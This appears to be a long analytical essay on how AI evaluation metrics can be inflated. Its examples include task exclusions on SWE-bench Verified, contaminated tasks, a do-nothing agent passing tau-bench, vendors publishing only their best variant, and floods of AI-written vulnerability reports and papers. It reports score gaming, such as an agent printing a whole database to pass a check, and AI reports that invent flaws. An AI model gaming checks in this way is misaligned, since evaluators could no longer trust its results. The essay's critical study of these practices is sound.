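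Two days before GPT-5 came out, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reported 74.5% on all 500 tasks and noted that OpenAI's scores covered only 477. GPT-5 scored 0.4 points higher than Opus 4.1, but on the full test it would have stayed ahead only if it had passed at least 16 of the missing 23 tasks. It would have stayed ahead of o3 even if o3 had passed all 23 and GPT-5 none, by 71.4% to about 70.5%.

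In September, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) said the company had fixed the problem and now reported results on all 500 tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives GPT-5's score in that release as 72.8%.

| GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | 477 | 74.9% |
| The same, if the other 23 failed | 500 | 71.4% |
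| The same, if the other 23 passed | 500 | 76.0% |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | 500 | 72.8% |
| Vals AI, common set-up | 500 | 69.0% |

The September score is 1.7 points below that of Claude Opus 4.1. If the missing tasks explain the whole drop from 74.9%, GPT-5 passed only about seven of them. But other things may have changed between the two measurements, and chance alone can move a score on 500 tasks by a point or two.

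The last row, from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, is below even the lower limit, so the missing tasks can't account for it. Vals AI gives every model the same simple scaffold (the program that connects a model to its tools), while OpenAI used its own set-up. Scaffolds can change a score by more than 23 tasks can. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, note that a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%.

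OpenAI had been more careful a few months earlier, when *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gave a score of 54.6% and added that it would be 52.1% if the 23 omitted tasks were counted as failures. The GPT-5 announcement listed the omitted tasks but did not give the score with them counted as failures.

### The case for leaving broken tasks out

If the correct solution to a task fails on the evaluator's computers, a model's failure on that task is not evidence about the model's ability. Counting such tasks as failures can badly understate what a system can do. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found this problem in OSWorld, which tests whether AI systems can operate ordinary computer programs, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). Thirteen of OSWorld's 46 web-browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on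 the web-browser tasks by 28 percentage points.

The research organization Epoch AI also leaves tasks out when it runs SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its computers. Some of those 16 have tests that need internet access, and others need incompatible software versions. Epoch AI describes such omissions as fairly common and mentions that Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic later fixed the problems and went back to using all 500.

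Epoch AI checked whether its exclusions matter by recalculating GPT-5 Mini's public leaderboard score without the 16 tasks. The score went from 59.9% on all 500 tasks to 59.8%, so GPT-5 Mini must have passed about ten of the 16, close to its average on the rest. The exclusions could change a score by 3.2 points in the worst case, but Epoch AI expects a much smaller effect because at least one leaderboard run had solved 11 of the 16.

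That is reassuring about Epoch AI's list, though it covers only one model. OpenAI's list is longer, and the September score suggests that the tasks on it may have been harder than average for GPT-5. They were not a random sample. Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplies nearly half of the 500 tasks but only two of the 23 that OpenAI left out. Seven of the 23 come from the plotting library matplotlib.

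OpenAI had published the same list of 23 tasks with GPT-4.1, months before GPT-5 came out, which is good evidence that it didn't choose them to raise GPT-5's score.

### When an exclusion is neutral

Subtracting the full score from the reported one shows how much an exclusion raises the score:

$$\frac{m}{T}\,(p - r).$$

By the marginal test for a rate, leaving out a group of tasks raises the score only if the model does worse on those tasks than on the rest.

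An evaluator usually can't know $r$ but can choose tasks for reasons unrelated to the model. The safest way is to run each task's known correct solution before testing any model and drop the tasks whose solutions fail. The omitted tasks may still be harder or easier than average, so the score may differ from the score on the full test. But models' scores are comparable if every model is scored on the same remaining tasks.

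The comparison between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not meet the second condition, because OpenAI used 477 tasks and Anthropic used 500. Since OpenAI named the tasks it left out, Anthropic could have calculated Opus 4.1's score on the same 477. Without that calculation, the score could be anywhere from about 73% to 78%.

Exclusions are much harder to defend when the model may have caused the fault. Suppose a model passes 350 of 500 tasks and fails 100, and its other 50 runs end because it ran out of time or sent commands its tools couldn't read. Its score is 70% if those 50 runs count as failures and 78% if the evaluator discards them as technical errors. Models probably run out of time more often on hard tasks, so discarding those runs removes tasks the model was likely to fail. When Brand and Denain saw models fail to use the tools correctly, those runs counted as failures.

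Repeating runs that crashed can cause a similar bias. A second run is fair if the crash had nothing to do with the model. But if the evaluator repeats failed runs and not successful ones, the model gets two chances at the tasks it is most likely to fail.

### An audit of the tasks that models fail

Even tasks that run properly can be faulty. In 2025, Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved and judged 14 of them invalid. They estimated that 5% to 10% of all tasks in the test were faulty, which they considered relatively low.

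OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a larger audit, in which at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required particular details of the code and so rejected many correct solutions. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. One task's tests called a function named `get_annotation`, but the description didn't mention that name, so solutions that used any other name failed.

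The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI selected because o3 had trouble with them, so it doesn't show that most of the test is flawed. But the 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500, well above Brand and Denain's estimate, and the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit may include more.

Dropping only the 82 tasks would have biased scores upward, because an audit of failures finds mainly the flaws that make scores too low. Other tasks have the opposite flaw, with tests so lax that a wrong solution can pass, and these would have stayed in the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues cite a study that found wrong solutions passing in 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A fair audit would also have to examine a sample of the successes.

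By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0% in Vals AI's tests, although no model could have scored above 83.6% if the 82 tasks had been impossible. It failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Perhaps many of them were easier to pass than the auditors thought, since a very good programmer can sometimes guess what a hidden test will require.

OpenAI also found signs that models had been trained on the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, the model's written reasoning included a setting that the hidden tests required but the task didn't, and correctly named the Django release that introduced it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions when given suitable prompts. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended the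 newer SWE-bench Pro. Vals AI no longer runs SWE-bench Verified on new models because scores are close to the maximum.

The omission of 23 tasks still affected a comparison OpenAI made after the practice had ended. To show that progress had slowed, OpenAI wrote that the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The 74.9% is GPT-5's score on 477 tasks. Starting from the 72.8% on all 500, the rise would be about eight points instead of six.

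### Removing questions that are too easy

Evaluators also remove questions that nearly every model answers correctly, because such questions no longer separate good models from better ones. Artificial Analysis did this in October 2026 with version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. Most models' net scores fell, and the company explained that this was because the questions had changed rather than because the models had become worse.

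In a made-up example, a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 200 wrong, and leaves 200 blank. A stronger model gets 800 right and 100 wrong, and leaves 100 blank. The evaluator then removes 200 questions that both models answered correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 60% → 50% | 40 → 25 | 50% → 50% |
| Stronger | 80% → 75% | 70 → 62.5 | 50% → 50% |

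The weaker model loses more, so the gap in net score grows from 30 to 37.5 points and the new version separates the models better. The hallucination rate doesn't change, because its denominator contains only the questions a model did not get right. A model that did worse on the removed questions than on the rest would score higher after the change, which may be why some scores didn't fall.

This exclusion depends on how models performed, so it would be suspect if a company applied it only to its own model. Applying it to all the models at once mainly makes the test harder. Someone might still compare an old score with a new one, but the separate version number makes that less likely. Evaluators can sometimes repair tasks instead of leaving them out. Artificial Analysis describes Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer's command line, as a version with corrected instructions and environments,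 so that scores depend on the system being tested and not on faults in the test.

### An agent that passes by doing nothing

Some scorers of long answers leave empty responses out of the score. An evaluator can also count an empty response as a failure or, by mistake, as a success. Zhu and colleagues found this mistake in τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service for an airline and an online shop. A simulated customer makes a request, and the agent can look up and change records in a database. The benchmark mainly checks whether the database ends up in the expected state.

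Some of the requests break the company's rules, such as a request to change a ticket that can't be changed. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes these tasks too. They make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent that returns only empty responses therefore scores 38% on the airline part, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

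Several stronger models have also done worse than the do-nothing agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on 50 airline tasks with the same general-purpose scaffold. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, but GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored 30%, o3 20% and DeepSeek R1 10%. The do-nothing agent's 38% is 19 of 50 tasks, and GPT-5 passed 15. GPT-5 must have failed at least four of the 19 tasks that an agent could pass by leaving the database alone, probably because it made changes that the airline's rules forbade.

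A high score on these tasks can therefore reflect caution as well as skill, just as a high refusal rate can. Evaluators could fix this in a similar way, by reporting scores for the 19 impossible requests and the 31 possible ones separately. The do-nothing agent would then score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. Subtracting 38 points from every score would be a worse correction, because real agents don't pass all the impossible requests.

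The test also rewarded the opposite behavior. For a few tasks, the check looks for certain text from the database anywhere in the agent's reply, so an agent can pass by printing the entire database. This raised the score an agent could get without doing any real work from 38% to 40%. Printing the database is volume inflation on a small scale, because the agent gives every possible answer and the check ignores the wrong ones.

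Later versions of the benchmark may still pass agents that do nothing. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes the successor, τ²-bench, as keeping the airline and shop tasks and adding 114 on telephone support, and it mentions no change in how the older tasks are scored. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still defines success on the original test as changing the database to match the expected outcome. Its description calls this check rigorous and does not mention agents that pass without acting.

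Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing a trivial agent's score next to the others. This takes almost no effort and would have exposed the problem. It would also help with other benchmarks, since the team found serious flaws in most of the ten agent benchmarks they examined. In WebArena, a test of using websites, an AI judge accepted empty replies to tasks whose expected answer was "N/A".

### Publishing only the best version

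A company can also leave out whole results. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, some developers could test unreleased models under false names and choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million comparisons and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in a single month before releasing Llama 4. The public ranking didn't show how many variants a company had tried.

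Every rating has some random error, so choosing the highest of many ratings inflates the score even if the variants are equally good. The highest of 27 independent ratings will on average be about two standard errors above the true value. If the standard error is 10 points, that is a gain of about 20 points with no improvement in the model. With three variants, the gain would be about 8 points.

Meta's variants probably differed in quality, in which case part of the advantage of choosing the best one was real. Singh and colleagues also accept that private testing has legitimate uses. The bias comes from using the same votes to choose a model and to rate it. Rating the chosen model only on votes cast after the choice would remove this bias. A developer could still gain by choosing a variant that voters like and releasing a different one, because the site didn't guarantee that the public could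 use the ranked version.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the other developers on the site, and they disclose this. They began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals. In December 2024, after Cohere asked about this, the site's organizers published a policy that promised to treat models consistently in how often they appeared. Singh and colleagues say the differences continued. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. Developers can train on such data. In one of the study's experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

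Singh and colleagues propose that the site permanently publish the result of every variant, including private ones, and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. The limit would reduce the gain from luck, and publishing every result would let readers see how many variants a developer tried to get its winning score.

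## Counting what AI produces: software flaws, papers and discoveries

Companies often describe what AI can do by counting what it has produced, such as flaws found in software, mathematics papers or predicted materials. Adding any item that has a chance of counting tends to raise such a total. When each item took days of skilled work, people had little reason to spend them on one that was unlikely to succeed. With AI, many items take much less work to produce, but checking them is often as slow as before.

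Suppose a company pays \$500 for each valid report of a security flaw, and a report costs \$100 to write. Writing one is worthwhile if its chance of being valid is above 20%. If an AI system can write the report for \$1, the threshold falls to 0.2%. At that level, the company would have to read about 500 reports to find a valid one.

### From candidates to fixes

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker could exploit). Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports flaws to each project's maintainers. The table shows the counts that Anthropic (2026) published on its dashboard for November 2.

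| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers received 3,225 of the reports directly, without the outside check, so the stages don't form a single chain. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet, so the first row counts the leads the models produced. Anthropic had over 29,000 candidates on October 8 but had managed to review only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Less than four weeks later, it had almost 9,000 more candidates and only a few hundred more reviews.

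The fix rate depends on which findings are counted. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 findings as fixed and listed 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. These figures come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck divided the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates and called the resulting rate of 0.6% a "staggering failure". But Anthropic hadn't yet told maintainers about most of those candidates, so the maintainers could hardly have fixed them. Among the 5,083 findings that the ledger lists as fixed or reported, the rate is 4.3%.

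With the dashboard's count of 629 patches, the rate rises to 12.4% of reports. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include every reported flaw that maintainers have released a fix for, while the 217 are only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. The choice of source also changes the trend. VulnCheck found just 15 new fixes between early September and early November, but the dashboard's count rose by 208 from the 421 patches that Garrity (2026) noted in VulnCheck's earlier review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

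Anthropic answers that a report can be valid long before anyone fixes the flaw. It calls patches a more reliable measure than confirmed findings, but a lagging one. A news report on longform.social says that in May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. At that point maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, according to the dashboard text quoted in Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). By November the patched share had risen from 6% to 12%, even though the number of reports had tripled.

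Sending a thousand new reports tomorrow would cut the November rate from 12.4% to 10.3% without changing the number of flaws fixed. A fairer measure would be the share of reports that maintainers patched within a set period, such as 90 days, excluding reports newer than that.

Even a fair fix rate wouldn't show which search did more good. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI-assisted search, KIberschutz, which verifies each finding before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 reported findings, a far higher rate than Anthropic's, but that amounts to 96 fixes compared with Anthropic's 629. But Anthropic also left maintainers with almost 4,500 open reports, compared with 24 from KIberschutz.

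### What counts as a true positive

The dashboard also gives a "true positive rate" of 94.2%, the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed. The firms have reviewed only 17% of candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes the ones it considers severe, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Confirmed findings also include bugs that somebody had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix.

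Anthropic's ledger counts a finding as a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Duplicates rose from 2 to about 1,670 in two months and make up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries. VulnCheck questions the rate partly because of this rise, which it mistakenly takes as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first while Anthropic's reports wait. In November Anthropic stopped counting duplicates, which helped lower three of its published totals. The unchecked candidates probably contain many more duplicates, so 37,966 probably overstates the number of separate flaws.

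### Reports to curl

Software maintainers receive the reports behind these totals. curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, has billions of installations. The project used to run a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. During 2025 it received a growing number of AI-written reports about crashes that had never happened and functions that didn't exist.

LWN reports that Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, first asked people submitting bug reports to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banning them didn't work well either, because they could open a new account the next day. curl ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that the money gave people too strong an incentive to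 make up problems.

The invented reports mostly stopped, but the volume kept growing. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), by April curl was receiving reports at about double the 2025 rate, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15% or 16%, about the level before the flood of AI reports. Ending the payments may have discouraged the worst reporters, but AI models also got better at finding flaws over the same months, so we can't tell from curl's experience how much each change helped.

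Better reports can take longer to handle because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Stenberg (2026) estimates in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each takes hours to days. curl was receiving about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly report of October 24. At three hours each, they would occupy nearly four people full time. From October 26, curl made reports of low and medium severity public so that more people could help. This also gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws, as Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*.

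curl then volunteered for Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, a service that sends findings to maintainers without human review. On November 5 it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the project's verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

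The report in the last row recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems. The success rate is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real bug does. Early on, when curl had rejected 19 of 34 reports, VulnCheck cited those verdicts as another reason to doubt Anthropic's 94.2%. The two figures don't conflict much, because most of the findings that curl rejected as vulnerabilities were real bugs, and Anthropic's rate includes bugs that maintainers may not consider worth fixing.

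Results from curl may not carry over to other software. People have searched its code for years, and the project recently became stricter about what it accepts as a vulnerability. In the Firefox browser, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*). Stenberg thinks the reports to curl are good but label bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily. Curl may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial.

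### A total and an average on HackerOne

HackerOne, a platform that curl and many companies use to receive reports, scores the people who send them. Reputation is a running total of points, and Signal is the average number of points per report. On the scale in HackerOne's documentation, a resolved report earns 7 points, one closed as merely informative earns 0, one closed as not applicable loses 5, and spam loses 10. (Duplicates and large bounties have their own rules.)

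If the only outcomes were resolved and not applicable, a report with probability $q$ of being valid would earn

$$7q - 5(1-q) = 12q - 5$$

points on average. Sending it would raise Reputation if $q$ were above 5/12, or about 42%. But a weak report often ends up as informative, which costs nothing, so someone can raise Reputation by sending many weak reports and hoping that a few succeed. Suppose curl had scored Anthropic's 45 findings this way, with five resolved, 36 informative and four not applicable. The sender would have gained 15 points, while the maintainers had 45 reports to assess.

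The same batch would have produced a Signal of only 0.33, so Signal discourages such mass reporting. Its weakness is that it rewards holding back good reports. With the same two outcomes, a report raises a Signal of $S$ on average only if

$$q > \frac{S+5}{12}.$$

Someone with a Signal of 6 should therefore send only reports that are at least 92% likely to be valid. The safest way to keep a perfect 7 is to send one report that is certain to be valid and then stop. If everyone did this, companies would lose useful warnings. Looking at both scores helps, because weak reports lower Signal and sending nothing doesn't raise Reputation. However, a person with a poor record can still start again under another name.

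### Twice as many recorded flaws

The growth goes well beyond Anthropic. The public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each known flaw a number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searching. It credits Anthropic with 442 of the 2026 entries, or about 0.5%, and knows of attacks using two of those.

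VulnCheck also finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If that share is steady, the number of exploited flaws has doubled along with the total, from about 670 (1.4% of 48,150) to about 1,400 (1.4% of 100,222).

Other counts show slower growth in attacks. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Cisco's security researchers found published flaws up 105% from a year earlier, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. On those figures, the exploited share fell by about a third. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, a yearly pace about two thirds higher than the 127 counted in all of 2025. These organizations use different lists, so no single growth rate is clearly right.

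The denominator is also unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a public site that tracks exploitation, deliberately shows the two counts side by side instead of dividing one by the other. One reason is that more organizations can now issue CVE numbers, so the catalogue would have grown even if software had the same flaws and people searched no harder. Each trivial flaw that receives a number lowers the exploited share without making anyone safer.

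The total number of flaws in Microsoft's monthly updates can be a poor measure of immediate danger. The updates listed an average of about 100 flaws a month before June, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws. An administrator deciding what to patch tonight mostly needs to know about the exploited flaws, but the total matters to anyone planning the testing and installation.

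### 722 manuscripts on 372 problems

Mathematical results can be much easier to check. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the 372 are about 9% of the problems it tried.

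| Figure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 722 manuscripts | How much is there to read? |
| 372 problems | How many problems did the model solve or advance? |
| 372 of about 4,000 (9%) | How often did it get somewhere on the problems OpenAI chose? |
| 3 of 722 (0.4%) | What share did OpenAI withdraw within a day? |

Splitting a result into two papers would raise the first figure but not the second. The 9% depends on which problems OpenAI chose, and easier problems would have raised it. The 0.4% can only grow as more people read the manuscripts.

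For mathematicians, the 372 is probably the most useful number. A low success rate matters much less when the producer can discard the failures before publishing. The failed attempts here used some of OpenAI's computing time, but nobody else had to read them. A 9% success rate would be very bad for security reports, because maintainers have to deal with the other 91%.

That requires a reliable way to recognize failures. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. A proof checker verifies every step, so a reader can confirm each additional proof quickly. In that situation a total is a good measure, and dividing by the number of attempts would only penalize the system for trying hard problems.

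Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, since a computer will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The count also has to be limited to a fixed list of problems that somebody else considered worth solving. Otherwise, a program could raise its count forever by proving that 2 + 2 = 4, that 2 + 3 = 5 and so on, much as a language model can pad a biography with trivial truths.

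### A limit on papers

Most papers have no automatic check. arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before peer review, relies on human moderators to screen submissions. On October 1, 2026, it began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv explained in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". It described the limit as a stopgap.

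Submissions rose again in October to 42,152, then a record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month's figure isn't enough to tell whether the limit failed, because the number might have been higher without it. But a limit per person doesn't limit the total, since 21,076 people could submit 42,152 papers at two each, and co-authors can take turns submitting. The rule mainly restrains the most prolific individuals, because one person would need thirty years to post 722 manuscripts.

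### 2.2 million predicted crystals

A computer check can also cover too little of what people want. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), by Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes GNoME, a system that proposes new crystals and predicts whether they are stable. A crystal is stable here if it couldn't reach a lower energy by separating into other known compounds. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the compounds in earlier databases.

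However, when the researchers also compared the new structures with one another, 381,000 were still stable. Independent experimenters had already made 736 of the stable structures. Over 80% of the structures that the final system picked as stable passed a standard physics calculation. That is a high success rate, but the calculation doesn't show whether anyone can make a crystal or would have a use for it.

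Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, reviewed the published structures and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. More than 18,000 of the structures contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium, which makes practical uses unlikely. Google DeepMind told the news site 404 Media that it stood by the paper and that scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. Those results support the accuracy of the predictions but are weaker evidence that the materials are useful. They also don't show that GNoME led anyone to a new material, because the scientists hadn't needed it to make them.

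A related project, A-Lab in Berkeley, tried to close this gap by making predicted compounds in a robotic laboratory. Its team reported in 2023 that it had produced 41 of 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the data and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms are arranged less regularly than the predictions assumed. So even a count of finished experiments depended on how carefully somebody had checked the results.

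### Limiting the burden of checking

Caps on submissions are easy to enforce, but they make someone with three excellent papers wait as long as someone with three poor ones. The curl project has a more flexible cap, which allows each contributor two open proposed code changes at a time. A contributor can submit another as soon as the maintainers finish with one, so the pace of submissions depends on how fast the maintainers work.

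A fee changes which items are worth sending. Return to the \$500 bounty, with reports that cost \$1 to write, and suppose the sender also leaves a \$50 deposit that the company keeps if the report is invalid. Sending a report is now worthwhile if

$$500q - 50(1-q) > 1,$$

which means $q$ must be above about 9% instead of 0.2%. The deposit works like the penalty for wrong answers on a factual test. But it could stop a student from reporting a real flaw, while a large company could easily afford deposits on thousands of doubtful ones. It also makes little sense for a project like curl, which no longer pays a bounty and would be charging people for trying to help.

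Checking before counting, as KIberschutz does and as Anthropic does when it uses outside firms, puts the burden of checking on the producer. This spares maintainers a lot of work, but the total can grow only as fast as the checking. Anthropic created OSS Scanner to get around that limit, which moved the checking back to the maintainers who had signed up for it. The limit largely disappears where a computer can do the whole check, as with a formal proof.

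Counting outcomes, such as released patches or high-severity ratings from the software's own maintainers, removes most of the reward for weak submissions. But outcomes take longer to count, and people may then aim for whichever outcome is counted. Some producers already supply patches along with the flaws they report. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading AI models to fix six serious vulnerabilities and found that the patches often blocked only some of the ways to exploit them. A project that accepted such a patch could mark the flaw as fixed while attackers could still exploit it.

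## How the metric designs compare on one example

Suppose a model is given 100 questions and can accurately estimate its chance of answering each correctly. The chance is 90% for 40 questions, 60% for another 30, and 20% for the remaining 30. The model can answer all of them, skip the 30 hardest, answer only the 40 easiest, or answer none. The table gives the expected results of each option under scores from the earlier sections. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that weren't correct, and lower is better.

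| Score | All 100 | Best 70 | Best 40 | None | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / blank | 60 / 40 / 0 | 54 / 16 / 30 | 36 / 4 / 60 | 0 / 0 / 100 | |
| Accuracy | 60% | 54% | 36% | 0% | All |
| F-score | 60.0% | 63.5% | 51.4% | 0% | Best 70 |
| Net score, penalty 1 | 20 | 38 | 32 | 0 | Best 70 |
| Net score, penalty 3 | −60 | 6 | 24 | 0 | Best 40 |
| Accuracy on attempted | 60.0% | 77.1% | 90.0% | undefined | Best 40 or fewer |
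| Hallucination rate | 100% | 34.8% | 6.3% | 0% | None |

The model's knowledge is the same in every column, but each of the four policies is best on some score. With a net score, the best policy depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Answering everything is best if the penalty is below 0.25, answering 70 if it is between 0.25 and 1.5, answering 40 if it is between 1.5 and 9, and answering nothing if it is above 9. Penalties of 2 and 5 would therefore lead to the same behavior here. On a real test, the chances of a correct answer are spread more evenly, so changing the penalty would affect at least a few answers.

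Accuracy on attempted questions is 90% on average whether the model answers all 40 of its best questions or only one of them. The filter that Terven and colleagues compared with their trained selector came close to answering only one question when they set its threshold for showing an answer at 85%. On 2,000 TriviaQA questions, the filter let through two answers, both right, so its error rate was 0%. The selector answered about 21% of the questions and got 11.3% of those wrong, but its net score was about 50 times higher than the filter's. On 500 questions from NQ-Open, the filter let through one answer, which was wrong, so its error rate was 100%.

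The next table lists what each score prevents, what it requires, and what a system can still do to raise it. It includes F1@K, the score for long answers that sets a target number of true claims.

| Score | Prevents | Needs | Exploit that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Leaving out hard questions | A fixed list of questions | Guessing on everything |
| Accuracy on attempted | Wild guesses | A minimum coverage | Answering only the surest questions |
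| F-score | Answering one question and stopping | A fixed list of questions | Guesses with a chance above half the score |
| F1@K | Very short answers | A target and a relevance check | Safe filler that passes the check |
| Net score | Guesses below the chosen bar | A price for errors and a usable confidence | Easy extra items, if the list is open |
| Hallucination rate | Guessing | Models with equal accuracy | Saying nothing |

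When nobody can fix the list in advance, as with reports of software flaws, a cap on submissions partly substitutes for a fixed list. If an evaluator has dropped tasks from a list, upper and lower bounds on the full score show how much the omission could affect it.

### A ratio sets its own price

The F-score and the net score with a penalty of 1 select the same 70 questions because their bars, about 32% and 50%, both lie between 20% and 60%. More generally, maximizing any ratio is the same as maximizing a net score with one particular penalty.

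Suppose each allowed choice of items has a total $N$ and a positive denominator $D$, and let $r$ be the best ratio anyone can reach. No choice has $N/D$ above $r$, so $N - rD$ is never above zero, and it equals zero only for the choices that reach $r$. Therefore

$$\max \frac{N}{D} = r \iff \max\,(N - rD) = 0,$$

and the same choices are best on both sides. Dinkelbach (1967), in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming*, gave a simpler proof of this theorem, which R. Jagannathan had published a year earlier, and based an algorithm on it. Ibaraki, Ishii and colleagues (1976), in *Algorithms for Quadratic Fractional Programming Problems*, credit the result to both.

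The algorithm starts with a guess at $r$, finds the choice with the highest $N - rD$, and uses that choice's ratio as the next guess. It stops when the highest value is zero. For accuracy on attempted questions, $N$ is the number of right answers and $D$ is the number of attempts. Answering everything gives a first guess of 0.6. At $r = 0.6$, each of the 40 easiest questions adds 0.3 to $N - rD$, the middle ones add nothing, and the hardest subtract 0.4 each. Answering only the 40 easiest raises the ratio to 0.9. At $r = 0.9$, no question raises $N - rD$, so the algorithm stops. The 40 easiest now add exactly zero each, so the model can drop any of them without changing its expected accuracy.

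For the F-score, $N$ is twice the number of right answers and $D$ is the 100 questions plus the number of attempts. The first guess is again 0.6, which sets the threshold for answering at 30%. That leaves 70 questions to answer and gives a ratio of 0.635. The threshold rises to 31.8%, but the same questions are answered, so the algorithm stops.

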